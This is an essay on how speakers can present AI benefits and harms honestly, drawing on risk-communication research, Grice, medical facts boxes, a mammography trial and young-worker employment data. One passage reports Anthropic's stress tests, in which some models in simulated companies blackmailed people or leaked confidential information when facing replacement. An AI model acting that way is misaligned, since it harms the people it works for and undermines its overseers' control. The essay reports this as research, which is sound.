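# How experts should present the risks and benefits of AI together

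## The problem of covering both sides of AI in one talk

Researchers, company founders and officials who speak in public about artificial intelligence (AI) have to cover both its benefits and its risks. The benefits include better diagnosis, cheaper software and faster science. The risks range from fraud and lost jobs to the end of human life, a possibility that some of the people building these systems take seriously. How much to say about each, in what words and with which numbers, is a question of risk communication, the field that studies how to tell people about hazards so that they can decide what to do. Doctors and climate scientists have worked on this question for decades. In AI, it became a public dispute in September 2026.

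### Coxon's warning and the UN panel

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, both leading AI companies. He warned on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later Fortune (2026) reported that the post had over 150 million views. Two of his former colleagues backed him publicly (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads a related team, said senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones. Critics replied that such warnings are hype that serves the companies.

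Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. He did not himself claim that it will, or even that it could. Anyone can check the claim about belief by asking developers, and Hubinger and Marks both confirmed it. The word "could" is harder to check, because it fits a chance of one in two and a chance of one in a million equally well. Coxon's sentence also includes a date, which makes it sound like a forecast.

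On 21 September, three members of the International Scientific Panel on AI spoke at an event alongside the UN General Assembly in New York. The panel is an independent body, created in 2025, that informs the UN's deliberations on AI. New Vision, a Ugandan newspaper, published the AFP news agency's report of the event as *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). The three speakers made different points, though the headline suggests they gave the same warning. AFP describes only one of them as answering a question about Coxon.

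Joelle Barral, an executive at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, said scientists should invest in finding out what they know and what they don't, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful".

Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate who co-chairs the panel, objected that people have long talked about AI risk as if either everyone is going to die or "it doesn't really matter". She called the truth "far more nuanced" and warned against turning it into ideology.

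Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair and one of the founders of modern AI research, wanted speakers to separate what scientists know about the risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, which experts still disagree about. He added that the trouble with "shouting very loudly" is that "someone else can also shout very loudly". He asked for a rational worldwide discussion that would consider both how uncertain and how severe the risks are.

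In statements that the United Nations published with the panel's July 2026 report, co-chair Bengio wrote that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, and co-chair Ressa called the risks, including those "to our species", too high. So a person can believe the worst outcome is a real possibility and still think sentences like Coxon's are a poor way to tell the public about it. Much of the commentary on the episode treated these two questions as one.

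### Three ways to mislead an audience

An audience can come away too alarmed, most easily when the word "could" is dropped. A Chinese account of the UN event, 陈 (2026), *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* (roughly, "UN experts rebut AI 'doomsday talk'"), quotes Coxon as saying that developers believe the technology 会 (which a reader would normally take as "will") bring about human extinction before 2030. The article was about experts cautioning against exaggeration, so the wording was hardly meant to frighten anyone. One-word qualifiers are easily lost. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, also worries that people will repeat a conditional warning in English as a date.

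The opposite error is to give too much comfort. Ten days after Coxon's post, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called the predictions irresponsible and unscientific in an interview that CBS News ran as *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). Revell (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, quotes him giving a "0% chance" that AI ends the world by 2030. He may well be right about 2030, and even someone who accepts Hubinger's figure, which covers a whole decade, could think four years far too soon. But zero is a much stronger claim than "very unlikely", because a person who really holds a probability of zero would not raise it whatever the evidence. A listener who hears "0%" will also probably forget the date. Davila Montenegro gives a less obvious example of unearned comfort, the argument that AI must be harmless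 because it has no human feelings. What a system does can hurt people whether or not it feels anything.

A careful speaker who wants to avoid both errors will often spend ten minutes on the promise of AI, ten minutes on the danger, and close with a line about great opportunities and great risks. Even if every sentence is accurate, the audience can leave believing that the benefits and harms are about equal. The speaker never said that, nobody knows whether it is true, and it would be quite a coincidence if it were. Equal time is neutral between two candidates for office, but between benefits and harms it works as an estimate, which the speaker has probably not tried to defend. Ressa's call for nuance is easy to mistake for a request to take a middle position.

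### Five terms

A house insurance policy is enough to explain the five terms that these errors turn on. (The figures are made up.)

Probability is how likely an event is over a stated period. For example, a particular house might have a 1 in 3,000 chance of burning down this year. Severity is how bad the event would be if it happened, such as a £300,000 loss for the whole house or £5,000 for a scorched kitchen.

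Expected value is calculated by multiplying the size of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If the chance of a kitchen fire is 1 in 100, it contributes £50 a year to the expected loss. A total loss is thirty times rarer but contributes £100. The expected loss is therefore £150 a year, and an insurer who charges less than that will lose money over the years.

A base rate is how often something happens in a relevant group, before anyone looks at the particular case. The insurer got the figure of 1 in 3,000 from 30,000 similar houses, ten of which burned down last year. It asks whether this owner has a smoke alarm only after finding that rate.

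Framing means choosing among wordings or formats that carry the same information but lead people to different judgments. "One house in 3,000 burns down each year" and "99.97% of houses get through the year safely" describe the same risk. "A 1 in 100 chance over a thirty-year mortgage" describes roughly the same risk too, but it sounds much worse.

The example also shows why AI is hard to assess. Suppose two insurers disagree about the chance of total loss, the rarest event, and one puts it at 1 in 300. The expected loss rises from £150 to £1,050, and nearly all of it now comes from the disputed estimate. Huang and Hubinger are much further apart than those two insurers, even allowing for their different dates, and there are no similar planets from which to calculate a frequency. Davila Montenegro points out that researchers can still analyse a risk without a historical frequency. They can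 study how a catastrophe might happen, test parts of that account and ask experts for their judgment. But anyone who gives a forecast on this basis should state its assumptions and say which observations would change it.

### Why medicine and climate science

Medicine is in a position similar to the insurer's. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by lot to take either a drug or a dummy pill, then count what happens to both groups. A doctor can then tell a patient how many out of 1,000 people like her will avoid a heart attack by taking the drug, and how many will get a bleeding ulcer from it. The benefit and the harm are measured in the same experiment, in the same units, and apply to the same person. That makes medicine the natural place to learn how to discuss benefits and harms together.

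Some uses of AI can be tested much as drugs are. A hospital can compare doctors who use a program to read scans with doctors who don't, and count the missed tumours and false alarms. The comparison with drugs is weaker beyond such uses. People can't refuse a changed labour market the way a patient can refuse a drug, and AI may benefit some people while harming others. AI models also change so quickly that by the time a careful trial is published, hardly anyone may still use the model it tested.

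Some of the most worrying evidence also cannot be expressed as a rate. Davila Montenegro describes tests that Anthropic reported in June 2025, in which 16 models worked inside simulated companies. When the models faced conflicting goals or the threat of replacement, some of them resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential information. The researchers had deliberately limited the models' harmless options. Davila Montenegro argues that such a stress test can reveal a dangerous mechanism without showing how often it would operate in ordinary use. The nearest medical equivalent is probably a laboratory finding that a high dose of some compound damages cells, which a doctor would want to know about but could not turn into a figure like "5 in 1,000".

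AI as a whole presents the same difficulties as climate science. Climate scientists have only one Earth, with no control group, and can't run the century twice. They have to describe a range of possible futures, the worst of which are severe and hard to assign probabilities to, while governments are deciding what to do. What happens also depends on those decisions, so an honest projection has to be conditional on them.

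Climate projections rest on the basic physics of greenhouse gases, which dates from the nineteenth century, and scientists can test their models against thermometer records, ice cores and warming that is already under way. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have nothing comparable, though they do have trends in AI ability. The research organisation METR, for example, times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. Davila Montenegro accepts that improvement on such tests matters for forecasting, but argues that predicting a deadline for catastrophe from a benchmark trend requires a causal model that the benchmark does not provide.

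A second difference between climate and AI matters more for a talk meant to cover both sides. Climate scientists mostly speak about harm and leave the benefits of burning fuel, which are already familiar, to others. With AI, the hoped-for cures and the feared disasters would come from the same growing abilities, and the largest benefits are about as speculative as the largest harms. A speaker can bias the talk, even before choosing any numbers, by demanding stronger evidence for the disasters than for the cures, or just as easily the reverse.

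### Where speakers and listeners start

Even a speaker who presents both sides well is talking to people who weigh benefits and harms differently. The most direct evidence comes from *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a study from RWTH Aachen University in Germany that compared how the public and academic AI experts perceive AI. The peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in April 2026.

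Brauner and colleagues wrote 71 short scenarios of what AI might do within ten years, such as creating many jobs, acting according to moral concepts or considering humans a threat. Each participant saw a random 15 and rated how likely each one was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how good or bad overall. After removing careless answers, they had responses from 119 experts and 1,100 members of the public, who came from a panel chosen to resemble the German population. The researchers converted the six-point answers to a scale from −100% to +100%, with zero as neutral, so the percentages are positions on a rating scale, not probabilities.

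| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen within ten years | +25.2% | +12.7% |
| Risky | +19.3% | +34.7% |
| Useful | +15.3% | −5.2% |
| Good overall | −4.0% | −19.7% |

The experts expected more to happen, saw less risk in it and found it more useful. But their overall view was slightly below neutral, and there were so few of them that the margin of error includes neutral.

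Brauner and colleagues then asked how people combine risk and benefit into an overall judgment. Both groups gave benefit more weight than risk, 1.95 times as much among the public and 3.19 times as much among experts. So an expert and a layperson could agree exactly on how risky and how useful something is and still disagree about whether it is a good idea.

In the survey, members of the public who saw high risk tended strongly to see low benefit (a correlation of −0.64, where −1 would be a perfect opposition). Among experts the link was much weaker, at −0.30. Psychologists call this pattern the affect heuristic, in which people judge risk and benefit partly from one general feeling. An expert who says "very useful and quite dangerous" is making two nearly separate statements, but many listeners may hear a contradiction and settle it by discounting one. That last step is an inference, since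 the survey recorded opinions and did not test how people respond to a talk.

The gap varied by topic. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the public worried about AI replacing human relationships, controlling information or escaping human control, all of which the experts thought unlikely. The two groups agreed about the danger of criminal misuse, and both liked the idea of AI making medical diagnoses. A speaker could start with either of these topics without first having to persuade the audience.

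The survey's numbers may not apply well to late 2026. Petrova notes that the researchers collected most of their data in Germany in early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT set off a wave of news coverage. They recruited the experts, who were academics, through their own contacts and emails to about 450 people, and half of the experts had five years' experience or less. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks belong to a different group, in which worry rises with seniority if Marks is right. A lab researcher in 2026 may well be more frightened than the audience, whereas the Aachen academics were less frightened. Either way, a speaker's own sense of balance is a poor guide to what listeners will take from the talk, and an academic who weighs risks and benefits as the surveyed experts did would tend to spend too little time on the risks that the audience came to hear about.

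## How a presentation can mislead without a false statement

A speaker who relies on her own sense of what matters will leave things out. Most of the audience won't know the subject well enough to notice, and will usually assume that nothing important is missing.

### What listeners infer from silence

*Logic and Conversation* (1975), by the philosopher Paul Grice, explains how people understand more than a speaker says. Suppose a driver tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and she answers that there is a garage round the corner. She has not said that the garage is open, but he will assume that it is, or at least may be, because otherwise her answer would be no use to him.

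Grice called the unstated part an implicature. He thought hearers can work it out because they assume that speakers are cooperating, and he described cooperation in a set of maxims. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires. Under the maxim of relation, they should be relevant. Under the maxim of quality, they should not say things they believe are false or lack adequate evidence for.

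A speaker might spend half an hour telling a hospital conference what an AI program can find in X-rays and never mention false alarms. If there were many, Grice's maxims of quantity and relation would both require her to say so. The audience has no reason to think she is being uncooperative, so it concludes that false alarms are rare or unimportant, although she never said that. Grice noted that a speaker who breaks a maxim quietly is liable to mislead.

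Leaving something out doesn't always reassure people. Grice imagines a reference for a philosophy job that says only that the candidate's English is excellent and that he comes to tutorials regularly. The reader knows that the teacher must have more to say, and concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy. The reader can infer this because he notices what is missing, which a lay audience at a talk on AI mostly can't do.

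People tend to be too trusting even when they know a speaker may be withholding something. In theory, silence should make them suspicious, because a speaker with good news would have shared it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* with a game in which one player had private information and chose whether to disclose it to another. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. A conference audience gets hardly any feedback on what a speaker left out.

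### Persuasion that looks like information

Public health agencies also talk to people who can't easily check what they hear. In *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* (2024), Rebecca Brown distinguishes informing from persuading by the communicator's aim. Someone who informs wants the listener to understand as fully and accurately as possible, and selects the facts the listener would find relevant given their own values. Someone who persuades wants the listener to believe or do a particular thing, and selects reasons that support it, which may all be good ones. Brown calls persuasion "sneaky" when it looks like information.

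Brown borrows an example from the philosopher McKenna. Craig has a chronic illness, and his doctor is keen on assistive technologies. The doctor spends a lot of time on their virtues and little on their downsides. Craig can reasonably assume that his doctor is telling him whatever is relevant, so if he hears of no downsides, he will conclude that there are none that matter to him. The doctor might reply that he considered the downsides and judged that the benefits outweighed them. Brown answers that the weighing was up to Craig. A doctor has to disclose every material risk, meaning any that a reasonable person in Craig's position would consider significant, and let the patient decide how much it counts.

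Outside the clinic no formal rules of disclosure apply, so Brown thinks much depends on tone. A leaflet in calm, mildly scientific language with some numbers leads readers to expect the balance they would get from a doctor. A poster that shames people for smoking near children may have other faults, but it creates no such expectation. An expert's talk on AI usually resembles the leaflet, because it has charts, citations and a professor's name on the first slide.

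### Missing sizes and missing doubts

Leaving out a harm altogether is only the crudest method. Brown and de Barra (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*, collected a dozen or so practices from health websites, including mismatched framing, in which benefits appear as relative risks and harms as absolute ones. Here are six of the others. (The AI sentences are invented.)

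| Practice | Example from health | The same thing in a talk on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the size of an effect | The NHS calls cervical screening one of the best protections against cervical cancer but doesn't say how much it helps | "AI is speeding up drug discovery" |
| Leaving out the denominator | Breast screening saves around 1,300 lives a year in the UK (out of how many women?) | "Criminals used AI in 5,000 frauds last year" |
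| Swamping the reader with outcomes | The Mayo Clinic lists over a dozen complications of obesity without saying how likely any of them is | A slide of twenty harms, from spam to extinction |
| Giving only the upper bound | Exercise lowers the risk of early death by "up to 30%" | "AI could take over up to half of office work" |
| Turning a correlation into a cause | The World Health Organization (WHO) says breastfeeding improves IQ, though some of the stronger studies find no effect | "Adopting AI makes companies grow faster" |
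| Confusing no evidence with evidence of none | The WHO said in April 2020 that there was no evidence of protection from a second Covid infection, which could mean that nobody had looked | "There is no evidence that AI could escape human control" |

Most of the AI sentences could be true. Some would encourage an audience and some would alarm it, but using all six would not make a speaker more balanced.

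Brown and de Barra also describe "uncertainty laundering", in which the communicator drops the researchers' doubts. The NHS website called exercise a "miracle cure" and said it was medically proven that active people have a lower risk of depression. A meta-analysis of trials found that about four people have to take up exercise for one of them to get a meaningful improvement in depression. When the assessors did not know who had exercised, the effect was about half as large. Exercise probably does help, but the website did not tell readers that the size of the benefit is still rather unclear. Doctors often leave out uncertainty in person too. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* (Brown, de Barra and Earp, 2022) cites a study of 1,057 consultations in which uncertainty came up in 1% of basic decisions and 17% of complex ones.

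Whether any of this is dishonest depends on intention, since deceiving someone means misleading them on purpose. Quoting only the upper bound looks like paltering, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression". A car seller palters if a buyer asks about mechanical problems and he replies that the car drives very smoothly. Brown and de Barra think that leaving out denominators and piling up outcomes can be manipulative, because these practices draw attention to things that shouldn't affect the decision. Uncertainty laundering resembles what philosophers call bullshitting, or giving the impression of knowledge one doesn't have. It also resembles "wishful speaking", or asserting something on weak evidence because it would be good if other people believed it.

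Brown and de Barra claim only a resemblance, because outsiders can rarely be sure what a communicator intended. They also think the great majority of the people responsible mean well. Good intentions are not very reassuring for AI, because wishful speaking is probably most tempting to people who think the stakes are enormous, whether they fear extinction or hope for cures.

### Schneider's double ethical bind

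The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described this temptation in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. He said that scientists in effect promise to tell "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but", including every doubt and caveat. But they are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of a disastrous change in the climate, and that takes public support, which takes media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements", he said, and say little about any doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula can solve. Each scientist has to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest", he said, adding, "I hope that means being both."

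In 1996 the economist Julian Simon, in the American Physical Society's *APS News*, attributed to Schneider the statement that scientists should consider stretching the truth. Schneider had not said this, and Simon told the editor so after the issue had gone to print. Schneider printed the whole passage in his reply and complained that critics almost always left out the last line and the words "double ethical bind". He wrote that he had been objecting to soundbites, which give a scientist no time to cover either all the caveats or all the plausible threats. His solutions were to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to keep longer writings available, from editorials to books, for people who want the details.

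The full passage doesn't entirely clear him. "So we have to" sounds more like resignation than protest, and few television viewers will look up the caveats in a book. Still, his critics' version was much worse than the original, partly because they cut sentences he really said. A speaker with twenty minutes also can't blame the soundbite format for leaving out caveats.

His most useful advice was to keep scientific questions separate from choices of values. He urged scientists to tell their audiences that what can happen and how likely it is are scientific questions, while what to do is a choice of values. He also wanted them to say which of their probabilities were objective and which were subjective.

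Schneider left the balance to each scientist. In *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty*, Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer (2014) instead propose that scientists follow five principles: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, transparency about the process, and a statement of how uncertain the conclusions are. They argue that some of these matter in themselves, while others are means to an end that a speaker may trade off against each other. Precision is an obvious candidate for such trade-offs, though honesty presumably isn't.

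One example is the Fourth Assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. Its sea-level projections were incomplete because its scientists were so uncertain about whether the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets would disintegrate, and this could lead some readers to underestimate the danger. Grice describes the same clash between saying enough and saying only what one has evidence for. In his example, someone who doesn't know which town a friend lives in answers "Somewhere in the South of France", and the hearer can infer from the vague answer that the speaker doesn't know the town. But readers can't tell that a number is incomplete unless there is a warning next to it. A speaker on AI creates the same problem by giving figures for fraud but skipping loss of control because nobody has a reliable figure for it.

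### Selection and advocacy

Every talk leaves out nearly everything there is to say, so selection can't itself be the fault. Grice's second maxim of quantity tells speakers not to say more than is required, though he doubted whether the maxim was needed. Brown also accepts that speakers must select, provided that the listener's values guide the selection and not the result the speaker wants. That seems right, but it's hard to apply because people in an audience of two hundred have different values, and speakers often can't see their own motives.

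Experts can also legitimately argue for a position. A speaker who openly campaigns for a ban on some kind of AI is no more deceptive than a used-car salesman who talks up a car, because the audience expects advocacy in both cases. Openness helps because, in Grice's theory, a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a clause, such as "I'm here to argue for a moratorium, and you should hear the other side from someone else". The audience then has no reason to infer from her silence about objections that there are none. She still shouldn't make claims she lacks evidence for.

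Some listeners may assume that every expert is selling something, even without the clause. Brown thinks their assumption makes sneaky persuasion less wrong but doesn't excuse it, because it is worse to mislead someone who expects honesty than to be candid with someone who expects a sales pitch.

She does allow for persuasion in emergencies, most plausibly when third parties could suffer great harm. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction could claim that exception, and so could someone who believes that each year of delay will lead to millions of deaths that AI medicine would have prevented. But both claims depend on estimates that the audience needs to judge, so neither speaker can use them to justify hiding the evidence against those estimates.

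### The omitted-fact test

Motives are hard to see, so it is easier to judge an omission by its effect. If the omitted fact would change the listener's answer to the question the speaker claims to address, they should include it or announce a narrower question. Grice comes close to this when he says that hearers will expect a detail if it would help them answer many of their further questions.

Listeners expect a presentation to answer the question suggested by its title, introduction and tone, whatever the speaker intended. As with material risks in medicine, the standard is what would matter to a reasonable person in that audience, so the speaker can leave out a fact that would sway only an unusual listener. A fact can change the size of the answer as well as its direction. For example, a hopeful talk that ends with "of course, there are risks" still leaves out how big they are.

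The audience of a talk called "The dangers of AI" wants to know what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. The speaker can leave out the fact that AI helps radiologists find tumours, because it doesn't affect any of those answers. But she can't leave out facts that make a danger look smaller. If she describes the models that resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's tests, she has to add that the researchers had deliberately limited the models' harmless options. Some benefits also affect how large a danger is. If the same tool helps attackers find weaknesses in software and helps defenders repair them, listeners need to hear about both uses to judge the danger.

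A talk about the risks of AI can mislead if it ends with a call to halt AI development. The speaker has moved from what can happen to what to do, and that decision also depends on the cures and savings a halt would delay. She should discuss these benefits or say that she has covered only one side of the choice.

People at a talk titled "The future of AI" will expect a broad survey. If the speaker covers only medicine, tutoring and cheap software, she leaves them to infer that experts see no serious danger. Even if she thinks human extinction from AI is a fantasy, she should tell them that some of the people who work on these systems disagree, because that disagreement exists whether or not their forecast is right. She can then explain why she thinks they are wrong. A pessimistic speaker should treat the benefits the same way. Either speaker could instead choose a narrower title. For example,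 "What AI could do for hospitals" would suit a talk on medical benefits, provided it also covered the false alarms these systems can raise.

A speaker can only apply the test to facts she remembers, and people tend to remember the ones that suit them. An easy remedy is to show the slides to a colleague who disagrees and ask which omission is the most annoying. It is harder to decide how much time each fact deserves, because a danger with a one in ten chance and a far less likely one could both pass the test.

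## Giving benefits and harms in the same units

After choosing which benefits and harms to mention, a speaker has to choose how to count them. Different accurate figures can make the same improvement sound huge or negligible. Medicine has the clearest examples, because anyone can turn the few simple counts from a drug trial into several quite different figures.

### One result written three ways

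Suppose 2 in 100 people with an illness die within five years if they don't take a certain drug, and 1 in 100 die if they do. We call these risks p₀ and p₁, respectively.

| Measure | Formula | Risk falls from 2% to 1% | Risk falls from 0.02% to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | p₁ ÷ p₀ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Relative risk reduction | (p₀ − p₁) ÷ p₀ | 50% | 50% |
| Absolute risk reduction | p₀ − p₁ | 10 in 1,000 | 0.1 in 1,000 |
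| Number needed to treat | 1 ÷ (p₀ − p₁) | 100 | 10,000 |

The number needed to treat is how many people have to take the drug, over the stated period, for one of them to avoid the outcome. If a drug raises a risk, the same subtraction gives the absolute increase, and 1 divided by that increase is the number of people treated for each one harmed.

The last column shows the same drug used against an illness that kills a hundredth as often. The relative reduction is still 50%, but the number of people who have to take the drug to save one life rises from 100 to 10,000. The absolute reduction is the relative reduction multiplied by the base rate (50% of 2% is one percentage point). A listener who hears only that a drug "halves the risk of death" can't work out the absolute reduction without the base rate.

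Relative figures are useful because they tend to be more consistent than absolute ones. A doctor can take the ratio from a trial and apply it to a patient whose base rate differs from the trial's, but this works only for someone who knows the patient's base rate.

### What the format does to choices

The way a benefit is expressed affects doctors too. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk*, a study protocol, notes that clinicians are more inclined to prescribe a drug when its benefit is given as a 50% cut in the relative risk of death than when the same benefit is given as a fall in risk from 2% to 1%, or as 100 patients needing treatment to prevent one death.

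*What do we know about communicating risk?* (Moore, Derry and colleagues, 2008) describes a study that presented the benefit of treatment in different ways to people with high blood pressure. Few would have refused treatment when shown the relative risk reduction, but 23% would have refused when shown the absolute reduction, 32% when shown the number needed to treat and 56% when shown their own probability of benefiting.

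Someone who learns that years of daily pills will probably make no difference to her may reasonably decline them. But an absolute figure isn't neutral either, because refusal more than doubled across the last three formats even though all of them show that the benefit is small. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013), a guide for people who write leaflets and tools for patients, reports that patients understand the number needed to treat poorly and that it may make a treatment seem more effective. In the blood pressure study it seems to have done the opposite, at least compared with the absolute reduction. The guide recommends giving absolute risks, as percentages or as frequencies such as "5 in 100", and saying which people the figure covers and over what time. Frequencies can make a risk seem larger than the equivalent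 percentage does, which also matters for extinction estimates.

### Mismatched framing

Mismatched framing presents a benefit and a harm in different formats, usually a relative figure for the benefit and an absolute one for the harm. Brown and de Barra give an example from the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening. The Task Force reported that sigmoidoscopy, an examination of the lower bowel with a tube, cut the risk of death by 59%, and that the instrument perforates the bowel in about 1 in 1,000 to 10,000 examinations. The reader sees a big number and a tiny one but can't compare them, because 59% of an unknown risk could be smaller than 1 in 1,000.

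Medical publications often give benefits and harms in different units. According to Brown and de Barra, cancer screening guidelines do this about half the time. In 2007, Artyom Sedrakyan and Chuck Shih checked leading medical journals and found the same mismatch in about a third of the articles.

*Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication* (Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills, 2004) reports a telephone survey of 952 adults in Michigan that tested how the format of risk information affects people's decisions. Respondents were asked to imagine a friend who was very likely to get a crippling bone disease and could greatly reduce her chances with a daily medicine. About 67% would have recommended it. The interviewers then added a harm and a further benefit, each in a randomly chosen format. Some people heard that the medicine would double the friend's risk of breast cancer, and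 others that it would raise the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Some heard that it would cut her risk of heart disease by more than half, and others that the risk would fall from 1 in 200 to 1 in 500.

When both figures were relative, most people turned against the medicine. When both were absolute, twice as many recommended it, though that was still only two-thirds of the original 67%. The mismatched version, with a relative benefit and an absolute harm, brought recommendations almost back to 67%. So roughly a fifth more of the people surveyed recommended the medicine with mismatched figures than with absolute ones.

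The even-handed version didn't work very well either. Out of 10,000 women, the medicine would prevent 30 cases of heart disease and cause one of breast cancer. Support fell, though these figures should have made the medicine more attractive unless people think breast cancer is thirty times worse. Hembroff and colleagues call the decisions in the absolute format generally rational, but that seems too favorable. One likely reason for the fall is that people had to compare 1 in 200, 1 in 500 and 2 in 10,000 in their heads, over the phone. Trevena and colleagues warn against this, citing strong evidence that "1 in x" figures with changing denominators are harder to understand and make risks seem higher.

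### The drug facts box

Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two American doctors, designed a one-page table called the drug facts box that gives a drug's benefits and harms in the same units. It describes who took part in the drug's trials and for how long. It then lists the outcomes in rows, benefits before harms, with one column for people who took the drug and another for people who took a dummy pill or a rival drug. Every figure is a share of the people in its column, so a reader can compare the heart attacks prevented with the side effects caused without converting anything.

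Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published two randomised trials of the drug facts box in 2009. Participants received real advertisements for two drugs, each with either the usual page of small print or a box. In the trial of heartburn drugs, 70% of people given boxes recognised which drug worked better, compared with 8% of the others, and 68% said they would choose that drug, compared with 31%. In the trial of drugs to prevent heart disease, 72% of people given boxes could say correctly how much a statin (a cholesterol drug) lowered the risk, compared with 9% of the others.

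Those effects are very large, but small print is a weak comparison and the choices were hypothetical. The readers also had the table in front of them, whereas an audience sees it only while the slide is up. The bigger obstacle for a speaker on AI is that such a table requires a trial comparing two groups, and few uses of AI have had one, though breast screening has.

### An AI benefit per 1,000 women

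*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. In the standard arm, two radiologists read each woman's images. In the other arm, an AI program selected which images needed one reader and which needed two, and helped the readers spot suspicious areas.

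The trial's most quotable result is its sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, which was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with the standard method. Doctors diagnosed the remaining cancers, called interval cancers, between screenings or within two years of the last one. Sensitivity counts only women who have cancer. A woman going for a mammogram doesn't know whether she has it, so she needs a figure for all the women screened.

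Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the detection rates from an earlier analysis of the same trial. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference in interval cancers. These two sources and the main paper provide enough data for a rough facts box.

| Per 1,000 women screened | With AI | Two radiologists | Absolute difference | Relative difference |
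|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.4 more | 29% more |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.21 fewer | 12% fewer |
| False alarms | about 15 | about 15 | none | none |

Screening found cancer in about one more woman in every 700, without more false alarms, and the radiologists did 44% less reading. The extra detection is a real gain, but a good deal smaller than many people would imagine on hearing "80.5% against 73.8%".

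The 12% difference is about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, or one fewer for every 4,800. The margin of error runs from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more per 1,000, or from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to check that AI wouldn't increase interval cancers by more than 20%. It passed that test but didn't show a reduction. Allegretto nevertheless wrote in the trade press article *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that AI support "reduces interval cancer diagnosis by 12%".

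Unlike the percentages, the table also shows that interval cancers fell by much less than the number of cancers found at screening rose. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced before the next screening, interval cancers should have dropped by about 1.4 per 1,000, not 0.2. Some would probably have surfaced later, and finding those early may save lives. Others may have been so slow-growing that they would never have troubled the woman, in which case treating them does only harm. Doctors call finding such cancers overdiagnosis. Both kinds count as successes when sensitivity is calculated, and Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

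A speaker could say this in four sentences. "Out of 1,000 women, AI-supported screening found about one more cancer than two radiologists did. False alarms stayed the same, at about 15. The radiologists had much less reading to do. The trial didn't measure whether any of this saves lives."

### An AI harm per 100 young workers

There is no randomised trial of AI's effect on jobs, but there are good payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP to follow millions of American workers through June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could do. They report that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of their less-exposed peers.

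The 19% is the gap between young people's employment in the exposed occupations and the level it would have reached if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. Since November 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, their employment has fallen by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the less exposed ones. For every 100 young workers each group had then, the exposed occupations now have 89 and the less exposed ones 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. A listener may easily take the figure to mean that AI has put 19% of young people out of work.

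In absolute terms, of every 100 young workers at these firms in November 2022, about 57 were in exposed occupations and 43 in the others. By June 2026 there were about 51 and 47, or 98 in total. If the exposed jobs had grown at the same rate as the others, about 63 young people would have been in them, 12 more than there were. Over the same period, employment at all ages grew by about 6%.

A speaker can therefore correctly say 19%, 12 in 100, 11% or 2%. The first two measure how far young people in exposed work have fallen behind. The 11% is how much smaller that group has become, and the 2% is how much smaller the whole age group has become. None of them measures how many jobs were lost because of AI. The gap comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for differences in education, the gap between the most and least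 exposed fifths shrank from about 18 percentage points to 9. They describe their results as early indicators, not causal estimates.

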